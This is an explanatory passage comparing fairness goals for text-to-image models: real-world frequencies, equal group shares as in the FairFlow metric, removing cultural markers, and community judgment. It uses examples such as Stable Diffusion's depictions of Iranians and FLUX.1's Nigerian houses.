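Anyone can check whether images match real frequencies. Stable Diffusion 2 clearly fails this test in how often it shows Iranians wearing turbans. But statistics don't exist for most details, and those that do often describe the wrong population. *BiasIG* uses American figures for occupations and calls its references "practical proxies rather than universal fairness targets". Accurate proportions can also hide minorities from users who see only a few images. A group that makes up 2% of a country would be missing from about 92% of sets of four images (0.98⁴ ≈ 0.92).

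Showing every possibility equally often would make such groups visible. Basu and colleagues chose this goal for affluence in GeoDiv, to promote inclusivity. The cost is accuracy, as with GeoDiv's road question. *FairFlow* also rewards equal shares:

fairness = 1 − Σ|pᵢ − 1/k| / (2(1 − 1/k))

Here pᵢ is the share of group i and k is the number of groups. Favoring equal shares is defensible for the gender of engineers. But for images of Iranians, the formula would give a perfect 1 if half wore turbans and 0.004 if the images matched the estimated real rate of 0.2%.

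Removing cultural markers altogether can make images of one country look like another. FLUX.1's Nigerian houses came to look American when the markers were removed, and naming the country had made Stable Diffusion's images more familiar to residents. Jha and colleagues do not advocate stereotype-neutral images. However, most chairs and cars look much the same everywhere, and weakening the region word brought images closer to photographs that residents had taken.

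The remaining option is to let users or the depicted communities decide. Residents can recognize an insult or a misplaced headpiece that statistics would miss, and the *SCoFT* raters preferred the model that had learned from residents' pictures. But five contributors can't speak for India or Nigeria, and communities disagree among themselves. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method of finding consensus among raters may undervalue marginalized views. Users, in turn, may not know that a picture of a street in Addis Ababa needs correcting if they have never seen one.

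These goals conflict mainly over what a model should do when the prompt doesn't specify a detail. None of them justifies drawing a hut when the user asked for a mansion, so developers could work on that failure without first agreeing on what a typical Ethiopian car looks like.
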